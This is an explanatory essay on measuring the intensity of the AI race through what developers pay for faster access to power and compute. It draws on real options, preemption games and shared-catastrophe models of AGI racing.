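# Willingness to pay for speed as a measure of how intense the AI race is

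## What does it mean to pay for speed, and why might it reveal a race?

Companies that build artificial intelligence often pay extra to get electricity, chips and computing capacity sooner. Part of what they buy may be a lead over competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of others are each trying to build more capable systems before the rest do, a contest usually called the AI race. Many safety researchers worry that this pressure will lead developers to cut short testing and safety work. Outsiders cannot observe the pressure directly, but they can sometimes observe the prices companies pay for speed, which might indicate how strong it is. Economists have most of the tools needed to estimate this, but no published index combines them for AI, so the measure remains a proposal.

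A purchase in Texas is an example of paying for speed. In the late summer of 2026, Net Power, a company that develops gas-fired power plants, paid $40 million to take over another firm's contract to build a 123-megawatt plant, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Net Power Pays $40M Premium to Jump the Gas Turbine Line* (2026). The money bought an earlier place in the queue for gas turbines, not any equipment. New orders in the United States take about six years on average to arrive, according to a consultancy's estimate published by Reuters and cited in Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026).

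Net Power's willingness to pay is the most it would have paid before walking away. That might have been $41 million or $200 million, so the $40 million it paid is only a lower bound. Inferring what people value from what they choose, instead of from what they say, is called revealed preference, an idea that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. It suits this subject because executives have reasons to play up the race to investors and play it down to regulators. The inference assumes that the buyer knew the alternatives and spent carefully, but a manager who fears blame for a late project may pay more than the earlier date is worth to the company.

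*Bits-to-Watts* (Billimoria and Byers, 2026) applies similar reasoning to electricity. It uses the public prices of more than 75 types of cloud computer (machines that customers rent over the internet) to infer willingness to pay for the power that runs them. The estimates vary widely with region, time and the reliability of the service. They cover the value of having power at a given moment, but measuring racing requires the value of having it a month earlier.

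### The speed premium

The speed premium is the extra amount a buyer pays to get the same thing earlier, stated per month gained where possible. If the contract brought Net Power's plant forward by a hypothetical 20 months, the premium would be $2 million a month, or about $16,000 a month per megawatt.

The premium for speed is hard to measure when the faster option is not the same thing as the slower one. A used turbine in good condition costs $1.5 million to $1.7 million per megawatt, and a new one costs $2 million to $2.5 million. Dan Poole of ReflowX told Reuters, according to Bot Mutiny, that two used units had recently sold for $12.5 million, when new ones would cost about $35 million and take five years to deliver. The used units presumably have fewer working years left, so simply subtracting one price from the other would wrongly suggest that the buyer got power five years sooner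 and saved $22.5 million for doing so. The fair comparison is with what the same used machines would sell for if new ones were easy to get. Ana Amicarella, the chief executive of EthosEnergy, reports that asking prices for used machines have risen, and a speed premium would show up in that rise.

The largest known purchase of power equipment by an AI company is even harder to read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in September 2026 to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, gives the background from the Financial Times: OnePWR Solutions, a supplier in San Antonio, had ordered the machines from Caterpillar about two years before but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, then took over the orders instead, along with the installation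 work. It thereby avoided waiting for Caterpillar to fit another large order into its production schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. (Six years is the average for new turbines, and most reports of the deal just call the machines generators, so the wait that Anthropic avoided may have been shorter.)

So speed was a large part of what Anthropic got. Yet the $3.4 billion comes to $2 million per megawatt, the bottom of the range for new turbines. *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт* (2026), from the Russian outlet ServerNews, reports that OnePWR placed its order before the recent rise in prices, which is one likely reason for the low figure. Anthropic could have paid OnePWR a large premium and still have spent less than a buyer ordering turbines now. Both companies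 declined to comment, and it is unknown how much of the $3.4 billion paid for the earlier date.

A buyer who plans far enough ahead may pay no premium. According to Argus Media's *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026), the developer behind a west Texas data centre power project secured scarce turbines years before it had signed any customers, and the head start helped it win a deal with Chevron and Microsoft. A search for premiums would miss the value of its place in the queue.

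Some buyers also pay for certainty, which is easy to confuse with paying for speed. *The Power Certainty Premium* (Data Center Frontier, 2026) presents Jim Summers's argument that guaranteed delivery has become scarcer than power itself. Summers runs GPC Infrastructure, which sells guaranteed delivery of gas-fired power to data centres, so his claim deserves some skepticism. Still, a company might well pay to replace a promised date with a guaranteed one even if the date stayed the same, and that payment would not be a speed premium.

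### Three things called speed

In AI, "speed" can mean getting computing capacity earlier, getting faster output from a model that already exists, or developing the next model sooner.

AI developers in the race compete to produce the next model sooner, but they can't buy an earlier date directly. They can only buy inputs that may bring the date forward, such as chips, electricity and researchers, so any estimate of what an earlier date is worth has to come from the prices of these inputs.

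Prices are easiest to find for earlier capacity, but how much it matters for a race depends on the buyer. A landlord who opens a data centre early collects rent sooner, while a developer using the same building may train its next model sooner and gain a lead, or may only use the extra machines to serve existing customers. Getting capacity a month earlier brings the next model forward by a month only if a lack of capacity was holding it up and the researchers are ready to use the chips.

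Developers can also get capacity early by renting it. Citing a SpaceX prospectus, *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two data centre clusters, under an agreement that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. That price covers using the machines as well as getting them early, so we can't tell from it alone whether Anthropic is paying extra for speed.

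Some providers charge more for faster answers from a model, which is different from charging to develop a model sooner. A programmer waiting for an answer may gladly pay, but the payment reflects the value of the programmer's time and has little to do with who builds the next model. The exception is an AI developer that uses models to write its own code and run its own experiments, since faster answers could then shorten development.

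### Why developers need capacity, and what delays it

To train a model, a developer runs text and other data through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The developer also needs chips to test ideas on smaller models first, and to answer users once the model is on sale. More chips let it train a larger model, test more ideas or serve more customers, and if it is short of them it has to trade these off. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the advantage compounds, because stronger models attract customers and revenue and are also better tools for building the next generation.

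Computing capacity requires chips, a building to house them and electricity to run them, and a shortage of any one leaves the others idle. Electricity is now often the slowest to obtain. Rabobank estimates that a US data centre takes 12 to 24 months to build and 36 to 84 months to connect to the grid, so a finished building could wait one to six years for grid power. Many developers therefore generate their own power on site, using equipment ranging from fuel cells, available in 90 days, to heavy-duty turbines, which take three to seven years. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, the local utility's substation had approval for about 200 megawatts, but Oracle, a partner in the project, wanted 300. The campus therefore uses ten gas turbines as a primary power source, according to S&P Global.

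These delays also make announced deals a poor guide to who will have capacity and when. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity a company has under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is running.

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic explains that data centres "require longer lead times but represent a smaller fraction of total compute costs" than chips do (quoted in Hong (2026), *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*). The company therefore secures buildings early and puts off buying chips until it knows better what it needs. Getting power early can let a company start using chips worth many times as much as the generator, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that electricity generally costs a US AI data centre less than a tenth of its annual revenue. Even a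 company with no rivals could therefore sensibly pay a large percentage extra to get a generator sooner.

### What a premium is made of

A company that pays to open a data centre earlier gets up to three kinds of benefit. It earns revenue sooner, and money that comes sooner is worth more. It avoids waste, since during a delay it still owes interest on the project's loans and may have chips sitting in a warehouse. And it may gain from being ahead of its rivals, by winning customers they would otherwise have won or, in the extreme case, by building a lead that nobody can close.

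Only the gain from being ahead depends on having rivals, so only that part measures race intensity, which is how strongly the wish to arrive before rivals drives a developer's choice of speed. The no-rival benchmark is what the developer would pay to arrive a month sooner if no competitor could overtake it. The rival component is the developer's actual willingness to pay for that month minus the benchmark.

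Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a similar list to explain why delay is costly, citing late revenue, idle capital and compounding effects. The compounding effects are only partly due to the race, because they include both customers won from a competitor and better internal tools, which even a monopolist would want. Their main estimate is that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt US site more than $500 million. It comes from a financial model of one site's revenues, costs and taxes, and the inputs they list don't include a lead over rivals.

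A hypothetical example shows how the inference would work. A developer can buy a set of generators for delivery in 24 months for $500 million, or the same set in 14 months for $600 million. It takes the faster offer, paying an extra $100 million to get the generators ten months sooner, or $10 million a month. Earlier revenue is worth $6 million a month to this developer and avoided waste is worth $1 million, so its no-rival benchmark is $7 million a month. The rival component is therefore at least $3 million a month.

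The rival component could be much more than $3 million a month, because $10 million is the price the developer paid, and it might have paid several times that. A refused offer can set an upper limit. If the same developer turned down delivery in nine months for $750 million, it declined to pay another $150 million to save five more months, or $30 million a month. Assuming that each month is worth about the same, its willingness to pay lies between $10 million and $30 million a month, and the rival component between $3 million and $23 million. That range is wide, and refused offers seldom become public. However, if earlier revenue is worth $12 million a month instead of $6 million, the developer would have taken the 14-month offer even without a rival, and the price it paid is no evidence of a race.

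A rise in premiums over time also doesn't necessarily mean the race has intensified, because market prices depend on supply as well as demand. Global turbine orders exceed 100 gigawatts, while factories can make 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, according to Bot Mutiny. If a large factory closed tomorrow, premiums would jump even though no developer would be racing harder.

### From the premium to the prize, and from the prize to safety

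Even if an analyst isolated the rival component, it would still be a sum per month, and most people who ask about the race want to know how much the developers think winning is worth. To estimate that, the analyst needs to know how much a month's head start improves the developer's chance of winning. If it adds one percentage point, the $3 million a month from the invented example implies that the developer is acting as if the prize were worth $300 million. If it adds a tenth of a point, the same payment implies $3 billion.

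How much it matters to gain a month depends on the kind of contest. In a winner-take-all contest, such as a race for a patent, the first to arrive gets all or nearly all of the prize, so a small lead can decide the outcome. A month matters less when the runner-up also profits well. It also matters less to a developer two years ahead of the field than to one level with a rival, even if both believe in the same enormous prize. A low premium for speed could therefore mean that a developer expects little from winning, or that it already feels sure of winning.

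The link between a larger prize and weaker safety is even less certain. High premiums could be a warning because an extra month of testing, if it delays a release by a month, costs the developer as much as a month spent waiting for electricity, and a larger prize makes both more expensive. But a catastrophe could destroy the prize, so a larger prize also gives the developer more reason to be careful. Money spent on early electricity need not come out of the safety budget either, and a developer that gets its data centre six months early could spend some of those months on testing.

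## How does a rival change the value of waiting?

A company that commits to a data centre today gives up the chance to decide next year, when it will know more about demand, prices and its own models. Anthropic keeps part of that chance by putting off its chip purchases. Economists call this chance to learn more before making an irreversible investment the option to wait, and they value it using real options theory, a branch of finance. A firm with no rival often does best to delay even a profitable project, but a firm with a rival may lose the project to that rival if it waits.

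### The rule for a firm on its own

The usual textbook advice is to invest whenever a project's net present value is positive, meaning it is worth more than it costs. McDonald and Siegel (1982) showed in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that this advice leaves out the value of waiting, and they derived a rule that includes it. The version below simplifies their rule by holding the cost fixed.

The project costs I to build, and V is the value today of all the income it would bring if the firm built it now. V moves up and down at random. The rule depends on the interest rate r, the volatility s (the typical size of the random movement in V over a year) and the payout rate d, which is the yearly income from the finished project as a share of V. The firm misses this income while it waits. On average, V grows at r − d.

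Until the firm invests, all it has is the right to invest, which pays no income. The value of this right must therefore grow on average at the interest rate, or investors would rather hold something else. From that condition it follows that the right is worth A × V^b, where A is a constant and b is the root above one of the quadratic

½s²b(b − 1) + (r − d)b − r = 0.

Two more conditions determine when to invest. At the threshold, the right must be worth exactly what the firm gets by using it, so A × V^b = V − I. Both sides must also be rising at the same rate, so b × A × V^(b − 1) = 1, since otherwise the firm could gain by moving the threshold a little. Multiplying this last equation by V/b gives A × V^b = V/b. The threshold is therefore the point where V/b = V − I, or

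V = I × b/(b − 1).

With an interest rate of 8%, a payout rate of 6% and volatility of 40%, the quadratic becomes 0.08b² − 0.06b − 0.08 = 0. The positive root is about 1.44, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 times the cost. A firm that could build a data centre for $100 million would wait until it was worth $326 million. If the data centre were worth $200 million, building at once would make a profit of $100 million, but the right to build later would be worth about $112 million, so the firm would still wait.

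Most of this waiting is due to uncertainty about V. If V grew steadily with no randomness, the firm would wait only until V reached $133 million. Each year of delay saves $8 million of interest on the cost but gives up income equal to 6% of V, which is $8 million when V is $133 million. Volatility of 20% raises the threshold to twice the cost, and McDonald and Siegel's simulations gave the same result under reasonable assumptions. A firm that waits can invest if V rises and choose not to if V falls, and having that choice is worth more when V is more volatile.

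Paying for faster delivery can let a buyer commit later. A buyer at the back of a six-year queue for gas turbines has to commit six years before it gets any power. If it can buy a place near the front, it can watch the market for several more years before deciding. Part of a speed premium may therefore pay for the option to wait. A monopolist would pay that part too, so it belongs in the no-rival benchmark.

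### Leading and following

Now suppose that two identical firms can each build the project for $100 million. It is worth V to a firm that has the market to itself, and the firms split the market once both have built. The formulas below are a special case of the model in Mason and Weeds (2009), *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*.

The way to solve such a game is to start with the follower. By the time it has to decide, the leader has already built and there is nobody left to fear, so the follower uses the single-firm rule. If it will get a share f of the market, its project is worth f × V, and it invests when V reaches T = (I/f) × b/(b − 1). With an equal split, T is $651 million. Before then,

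value of following = (f × T − I) × (V/T)^b.

The term (V/T)^b is a discount for the time it may take V to reach T, and for the chance that it never does. The leader pays I at once and has the whole market until V reaches T, when it loses the share f to the follower. So

value of leading = V − I − f × T × (V/T)^b.

When V is low, leading is worse than following, because the leader spends $100 million on a project that earns little. With an equal split, leading and following are worth the same when V is about $201 million. Between that point and T, leading is better.

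If both firms agreed to wait for $326 million, as a lone firm would, either could gain by investing slightly earlier, because at that point leading is worth $106 million and following only $83 million. The other would then want to go earlier still. Investing early so that a rival doesn't get there first is called preemption. Here it stops only at $201 million, where leading and following are each worth about $41 million, so neither firm minds which role it gets. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) established that two firms adopting a new technology invest so early that leading is worth no more than following, a result called rent equalisation.

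When V is $201 million, the right to build would be worth $113 million to a lone firm. The two rivals together are worth only $83 million, even though the market brings in the same income whether one firm or two serve it. The $30 million difference is the cost of building too early and building twice.

The smaller the follower's share, the earlier the leader has to move. The table repeats the calculation for different splits.

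| Follower's share of the market | Leader invests when V reaches | Follower invests when V reaches | Value of each firm when the leader invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $201 million | $651 million | $41 million |
| 25% | $117 million | $1.3 billion | $7 million |
| 10% | $104 million | $3.3 billion | $2 million |
| 0% | $100 million | never | $0 |

The bottom row is the winner-take-all case. A firm that comes second gets nothing, so the threshold for going first falls to V = I. In this case, the textbook rule that McDonald and Siegel rejected, to invest whenever V exceeds I, is correct.

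Uncertainty also matters much less to a firm with a rival. A lone firm's threshold rises without limit as volatility rises. Mason and Weeds showed that if a leader has a lasting advantage, its threshold has a ceiling, however uncertain the project. In this example the ceiling is $200 million if the follower gets 25% of the market and $125 million if it gets 10%. If a developer keeps building at the same pace while its prospects become much harder to predict, it may be worried about a rival, although its project may also be so valuable that it would build anyway.

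### Why low profits don't show a small prize

In the winner-take-all case, the leader spends $100 million on a project worth $100 million. A lone firm in the same position would hold a right to invest worth $41 million, but competition destroys all of that value. Someone who saw only the leader's accounts would miss this loss and might conclude that the market was barely worth entering. A prize ten times larger would not help the winner, as long as V still started below the cost. V would reach $100 million sooner, so the race would begin sooner and the winner would again break even.

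When equipment is scarce, firms may have to compete on price instead of dates. Suppose a turbine shortage has kept both firms from building until V is $250 million, and then a single early delivery slot comes up for sale. Each firm would pay at most the value of leading minus the value of following, which is about $12 million if the follower gets half the market and about $136 million if it gets 10%. A firm with no rival, which could buy another slot later, would pay nothing extra, because at $250 million it would still rather wait.

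In this example the whole premium is due to the rival, but the premium doesn't measure the size of the market. The market is worth $250 million to a sole owner in both cases, yet the premium differs more than tenfold because the loser's payoff differs. A firm that paid the full $136 million for the slot would have about $6 million left, the same as its rival, and nearly all the gain from leading would go to the seller.

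A different kind of waste appears when V is already past the crossing point and neither firm has moved. Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, worked through a case in which each firm must choose without seeing the other's choice. The project costs 100, leading is worth 39, following is worth 28, and investing at the same moment leaves each firm with only 14. Each firm does best to invest with a probability of 45%, and to choose again if neither has moved. There is then a 28% chance that both invest at once. On average, each firm ends up with the follower's 28, because the risk of investing at the same time cancels the advantage of leading.

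If the prize is large enough, both firms can invest at once and still profit. But if spending more improves their odds, they can compete until the extra spending uses up that profit.

### When rivals hold back

A rival can make a firm wait longer. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models a contest for a patent in which the loser gets nothing, yet both firms may wait longer than a lone firm would.

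In Weeds's model, two firms compete for a patent whose value changes randomly over time. Each pays a fixed cost to start a research project, which then has a constant chance of success per year, so the firm that starts first may not win. Once one firm starts, the other could lose the patent at any moment. It therefore tends to respond quickly, and the first firm gets little time alone in the race. If both firms foresee this, they may wait until the patent is valuable enough for them to start together. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone begins the final sprint.

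This example keeps the interest rate, growth and volatility from the earlier one and gives each project a 5% chance of success per year. Weeds's equations imply that a lone firm would start research when the patent was worth 7.2 times the cost of the project. Two rivals might both wait until it was worth 10.4 times the cost. But the equations also allow an outcome in which each rival tries to start first, and one of them starts when the patent is worth 4.0 times the cost.

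The two outcomes have the same prize, costs and odds, and differ only in what each firm expects the other to do. Weeds favours the patient outcome because both firms do better in it, but firms that distrust each other might not reach it. An analyst who sees two developers moving slowly therefore cannot conclude that they expect little from winning.

Weeds found that this kind of delay becomes more likely when the value of the prize is more volatile and when research is slower to succeed. With the numbers above, the patient outcome disappears once the chance of success exceeds roughly 6% per year, or an average wait of about 17 years. AI developers that expect to finish their next model within about a year are far past that threshold. Delay is easier to imagine for a breakthrough that everyone believes is decades away. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites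 Weeds's result as the case for mutual delay, then asks what changes if a disaster would hit every competitor.

Firms that already sell in a market have another reason to wait. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) summarises a 1999 model by Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort in which two such firms can improve their products. If one does so, it takes business from the other, which then has to follow, and both end up earning only modestly more than before. They may do better if both wait until demand is much higher.

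In an example from Huisman and colleagues, the leader in an empty market invests when an index of demand reaches 6.26. If the firms have existing sales to protect, with the same costs and volatility, both can wait until the index reaches 24.63. AI developers already sell models, so in this respect they look more like the firms with existing sales. However, if leading alone is profitable enough, one firm will stop waiting no matter how uncertain demand is, and a developer that believes in a winner-take-all prize would expect leading to be that profitable.

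### Unequal rivals and hidden costs

The firms so far have been evenly matched. Kong and Kwok (2006), in *Real options in strategic investment games between two asymmetric firms*, let both costs and revenues differ, and found that a firm with a dominant advantage can wait for its own best moment, since its rival would not gain by going first. In patent races, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that even an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to preempt the competition, depending on whether the firm behind has a way to leapfrog the leader. There could therefore be no visible race even when the prize is huge.

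In one range of Huisman and colleagues' model, raising the weaker firm's costs increases that firm's value. The stronger firm faces less of a threat and invests later, so the weaker one keeps its existing profits for longer. Premiums for speed could therefore fall simply because one developer has pulled ahead.

Real companies also have to guess at each other's costs. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe a winner-take-all model by Bart Lambrecht and William Perraudin in which each firm knows only the odds that its rival will move. The threshold becomes

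V = I × (b + k)/(b − 1 + k),

where k measures how close the rival seems. Roughly, it is the percentage chance that the rival will invest during the next 1% rise in V. If k is zero, this is the single-firm rule, and if k is very large, the threshold falls to the cost. In the running example, a k of 1 cuts the threshold from 3.3 times the cost to 1.7 times, and a k of 5 cuts it to 1.2 times.

An analyst who knew V and I at the moment a firm first chose to invest could work backward from this formula to estimate how near the firm believed its rival to be. This estimate would measure competitive pressure, but not the size of the prize, because the analyst must already know V to calculate it.

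### More firms and repeated investment

Adding a competitor can make the leader invest either earlier or later. Fudenberg and Tirole found that rent equalisation does not generally extend to contests with more than two firms. In *Investment in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*, Bouis, Huisman and Kort (2006) found that when three firms enter one after another, the leader invests earlier than a monopolist would but later than it would with a single rival. The second firm hurries to enter before the third, so the leader has less time alone in the market and less to gain from rushing. Adding a fourth firm makes the leader invest earlier again, though still later than it would with a single rival. Counting the companies in the AI race is therefore a poor substitute for knowing how they compete.

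AI developers also build capacity repeatedly, while the firms in these models invest only once. In a 2002 model by the economist Steven Grenadier, firms can keep adding capacity in small steps, and each addition lowers the price that every firm gets. A monopolist builds cautiously because it bears the whole loss, whereas a firm with a tenth of the market bears only a tenth.

*Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx, 2009) gives formulas for how competition changes the price at which firms invest. If a 1% increase in total capacity lowers the price by 0.5%, a monopolist waits until the price is twice the level at which new capacity breaks even. With two equal firms, each waits until the price is 1.33 times that level, and with ten, only 1.05 times. Grenadier concluded that competition drastically erodes the value of the option to wait, a conclusion that Novy-Marx describes as broadly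 influential.

The main objection is that Grenadier's firms commit to their plans in advance. Each one chooses how much it will build at every future level of demand, and it keeps to that plan whatever the others do, even if a rival builds more than expected and the plan now loses money. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, showed that Grenadier's outcome does not hold once firms can react, because any of them could invest sooner and take the others' opportunities to grow. They also found an outcome that does hold, in which every firm invests as soon as it breaks even and the option to wait is worth nothing, which is a stronger form of Grenadier's own conclusion.

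But Novy-Marx found several other equilibrium outcomes, ranging from perfect competition to two firms acting together as a monopoly. The collusive outcome requires each firm to notice and respond to any extra investment immediately, which is hard to imagine when data centres take years to build.

Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, analyzed more fully how firms might respond to each other's capacity. If they follow simple rules that take little account of it, the result is what Steg calls a preemption trap, in which no investment earns more than it costs. If each firm would respond to a rival's extra building by building more itself, that prospect discourages both from overbuilding, and the option to wait keeps some of its value. Steg found a range of such outcomes, with an upper limit on how much of that value the firms can keep. The whole range is possible with the same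 demand, costs and number of firms, so even an analyst who knew all three could not work out the size of the prize from how early the firms build or how much they earn.

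## Does a shared risk of catastrophe slow the race?

In the games so far, the most a firm could lose was the money it invested. An advanced AI system might also cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, including the developer's rivals. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement, which Tan quotes, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fear of a catastrophe gives a developer a reason to slow down only if slowing down would make the catastrophe less likely. If a rival would take the same risk anyway, even a terrified developer may prefer to go first, so heavy spending on speed doesn't show that a company is unafraid.

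### Why the danger can cancel out

Tan models two rivals that can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Deploying it costs I. With probability p the system is safe and its market is worth V, of which the firm that didn't deploy gets a share S. With probability 1 − p the system causes a disaster that costs each rival D, whichever of them deployed it. So

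value of leading = (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

value of following = SpV − (1 − p)D.

As in an ordinary preemption game, each firm wants to go first once leading is worth more than following. The expected cost of the disaster, (1 − p)D, appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. The firms deploy as soon as V reaches the preemption threshold,

I/((1 − 2S)p).

A firm with no rival to fear would at least wait until deploying was worth more than doing nothing. That happens at the break-even threshold,

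(I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p).

Suppose that deploying costs 1, the winner takes everything, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each rival 20. The preemption threshold is then 1.25 and the break-even threshold is 6.25. If V, the value of winning, is 3, a firm that deploys expects to lose 2.6, but it expects to lose 4 if its rival deploys, so it deploys first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. A worse disaster widens this region: if the cost to each rival is 40 instead of 20, the break-even threshold rises to 11.25 while the preemption threshold stays at 1.25.

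In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of −4. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth 6.25 before a country launched it, and a more destructive war would raise that threshold.

### What the cancellation depends on

The most important assumption is that waiting does not lower the chance of ruin. In Tan's model, safety improves as firms spend longer on research, but Tan compares leading and following at the same date, so a firm that holds back faces whatever risk its rival takes that day.

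This comparison leaves out the case where neither firm deploys. When V is 3, each firm would then get 0, which is better than losing 2.6 or 4. A firm in the suicide region deploys only because it expects its rival to, and if each were confident the other would wait, both would wait.

That confidence may not last, because if V keeps growing, it will eventually pass 6.25, and deploying will then be worthwhile even after counting the disaster. Both firms can foresee that someone will deploy by then, so each may try to deploy before the other, as in an ordinary preemption game. This could bring the date forward to when V is only 1.25.

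The random process in the real options part of the model also does not drive the result, as Tan acknowledges. V moves in the same way as in the previous section, but neither threshold depends on its volatility or growth. Because the payoffs leave out the value of learning more before acting, the model shows which role a firm would prefer at the moment of deployment, but not how long it would wait to see whether its safety research succeeds.

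For the risk to cancel out, a disaster must also harm both firms equally, as extinction would. After a smaller accident, the firm responsible would probably face lawsuits and lose customers, and its rival might even gain. These losses do not cancel, because they fall only on the firm that deployed. If a disaster cost that firm a further 10 in damages, the preemption threshold in the example would rise from 1.25 to 3.75. Fear of being sued may therefore slow a developer more than fear of human extinction.

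Sharing the prize has a similar effect. If the follower got 25% of the market, the preemption threshold would be 2.5, and if it got half, neither firm would ever hurry to be first.

### Developers that think they are safer

A developer might believe that its own system would be safer than its rival's. In the winner-take-all case, the value of leading minus the value of following then becomes

pV − I + D(p − q),

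where p is the chance that its own system is safe and q is the chance that its rival's is. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, although it is a benefit to the developer and not a price that anyone pays.

Even a small difference in safety matters when the disaster is large. If the developer thinks it has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival has a 78% chance, the developer's preemption threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.75. If it puts the rival's chance at 75%, the threshold falls to zero, and the developer would deploy a system with no commercial value just to stop the rival from going first.

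Such a developer has more reason to hurry when the disaster would be worse. In the 78% case, doubling the cost of the disaster lowers the threshold again, from 0.75 to 0.25. Tan therefore expects that a limited accident could speed developers up, rather than frighten them into cooperating as some people hope. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Several rivals can sincerely believe they are the safest, even though at most one of them can be right.

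### When holding back makes sense

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two countries each choose to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the danger this creates.

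The table uses invented numbers. Coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of coming first.

| What a country and its rival do | Its payoff if c is 10 | Its payoff if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| It holds back and the rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

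When c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50, although they would each get 60 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country whose rival holds back does best to hold back too. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, because neither country gains by changing its own choice alone. In general, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 16 here.

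However, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium no matter how large c is. If the rival accelerates, a country gains 16 by accelerating too, whether c is 10 or 30, because it incurs c either way, so c cancels as it does in Tan's argument. A developer's best response to a known choice by its rival is the same in both models, but the models differ in what they assume the developer expects its rival to do. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate.

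Abraham and colleagues also assume that one reckless country creates as much danger as two. If a second one added to the danger, the cancellation would be incomplete. Suppose one country accelerating lowers each country's payoff by 30, and both accelerating lowers it by 50. A country with an accelerating rival would then get 14 by holding back and only 10 by accelerating too, so it would hold back whatever its rival did. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that each lab's speed adds to the danger, although the lab bears only part of what it adds.

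In a version with many rounds, the incentive to accelerate depends on how close AGI seems. When c is 10, a developer that accelerates alone has a net gain of 6 if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, a cautious developer needs to earn only about 0.7 more per round from ordinary AI products to offset that gain. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 6 more. In practice a cautious developer may well earn less, since newer models attract customers, and then c would have to be larger than 16 for developers to hold back.

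Other researchers have also found that danger can make cooperation possible. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) suggests that adding cumulative risks to a race game could create conditions for cooperation. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one country can be ahead of the other. In their model, racing is most likely when the two are nearly level. A country with a clear lead may choose to pause while the other keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

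### How far firms go before they stop

Abraham and colleagues' model gives firms only two speeds, so it can't show how much danger they would accept before stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that improve their technology at the same fixed speed, each until it decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

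While either firm is still developing, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has happened yet, depends on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both firms stop developing, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

A firm does best to continue development only while the percentage growth in its profits from further work exceeds the chance of disaster. For example, if another month of work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of disaster, the firm continues because it expects to gain more than it risks. Once the monthly chance of disaster passes 3%, it does better to stop.

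The growth in profits depends partly on how advanced the rival is, so Fudenberg and Koh calculated a range for how far the leading firm would go. It goes at least as far as it would if its rival had made no progress, and no further than a firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop. At that upper limit, a firm can stop safely because its rival will see that it has stopped and, with nobody left to race, will want to stop too.

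In one of their examples, better technology alone raises profits by 30% per unit of time, and the hazard starts at 20% and grows. If the firms split the market equally regardless of who is ahead, they stop at about time 1.0. If being ahead wins customers, the leading firm stops between times 1.9 and 3.5, when the hazard has reached 43% to 80%. Doubling the hazard throughout lowers that range to between 0.9 and 1.7, so here a more dangerous technology does shorten the race.

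Danger matters here, unlike in Tan's model, because a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop, and because the danger then ends. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if a finished technology stays dangerous. Stopping then only prevents the hazard from rising further, and the firm continues until its profit growth falls to

(rise in the hazard)/(discount rate + hazard).

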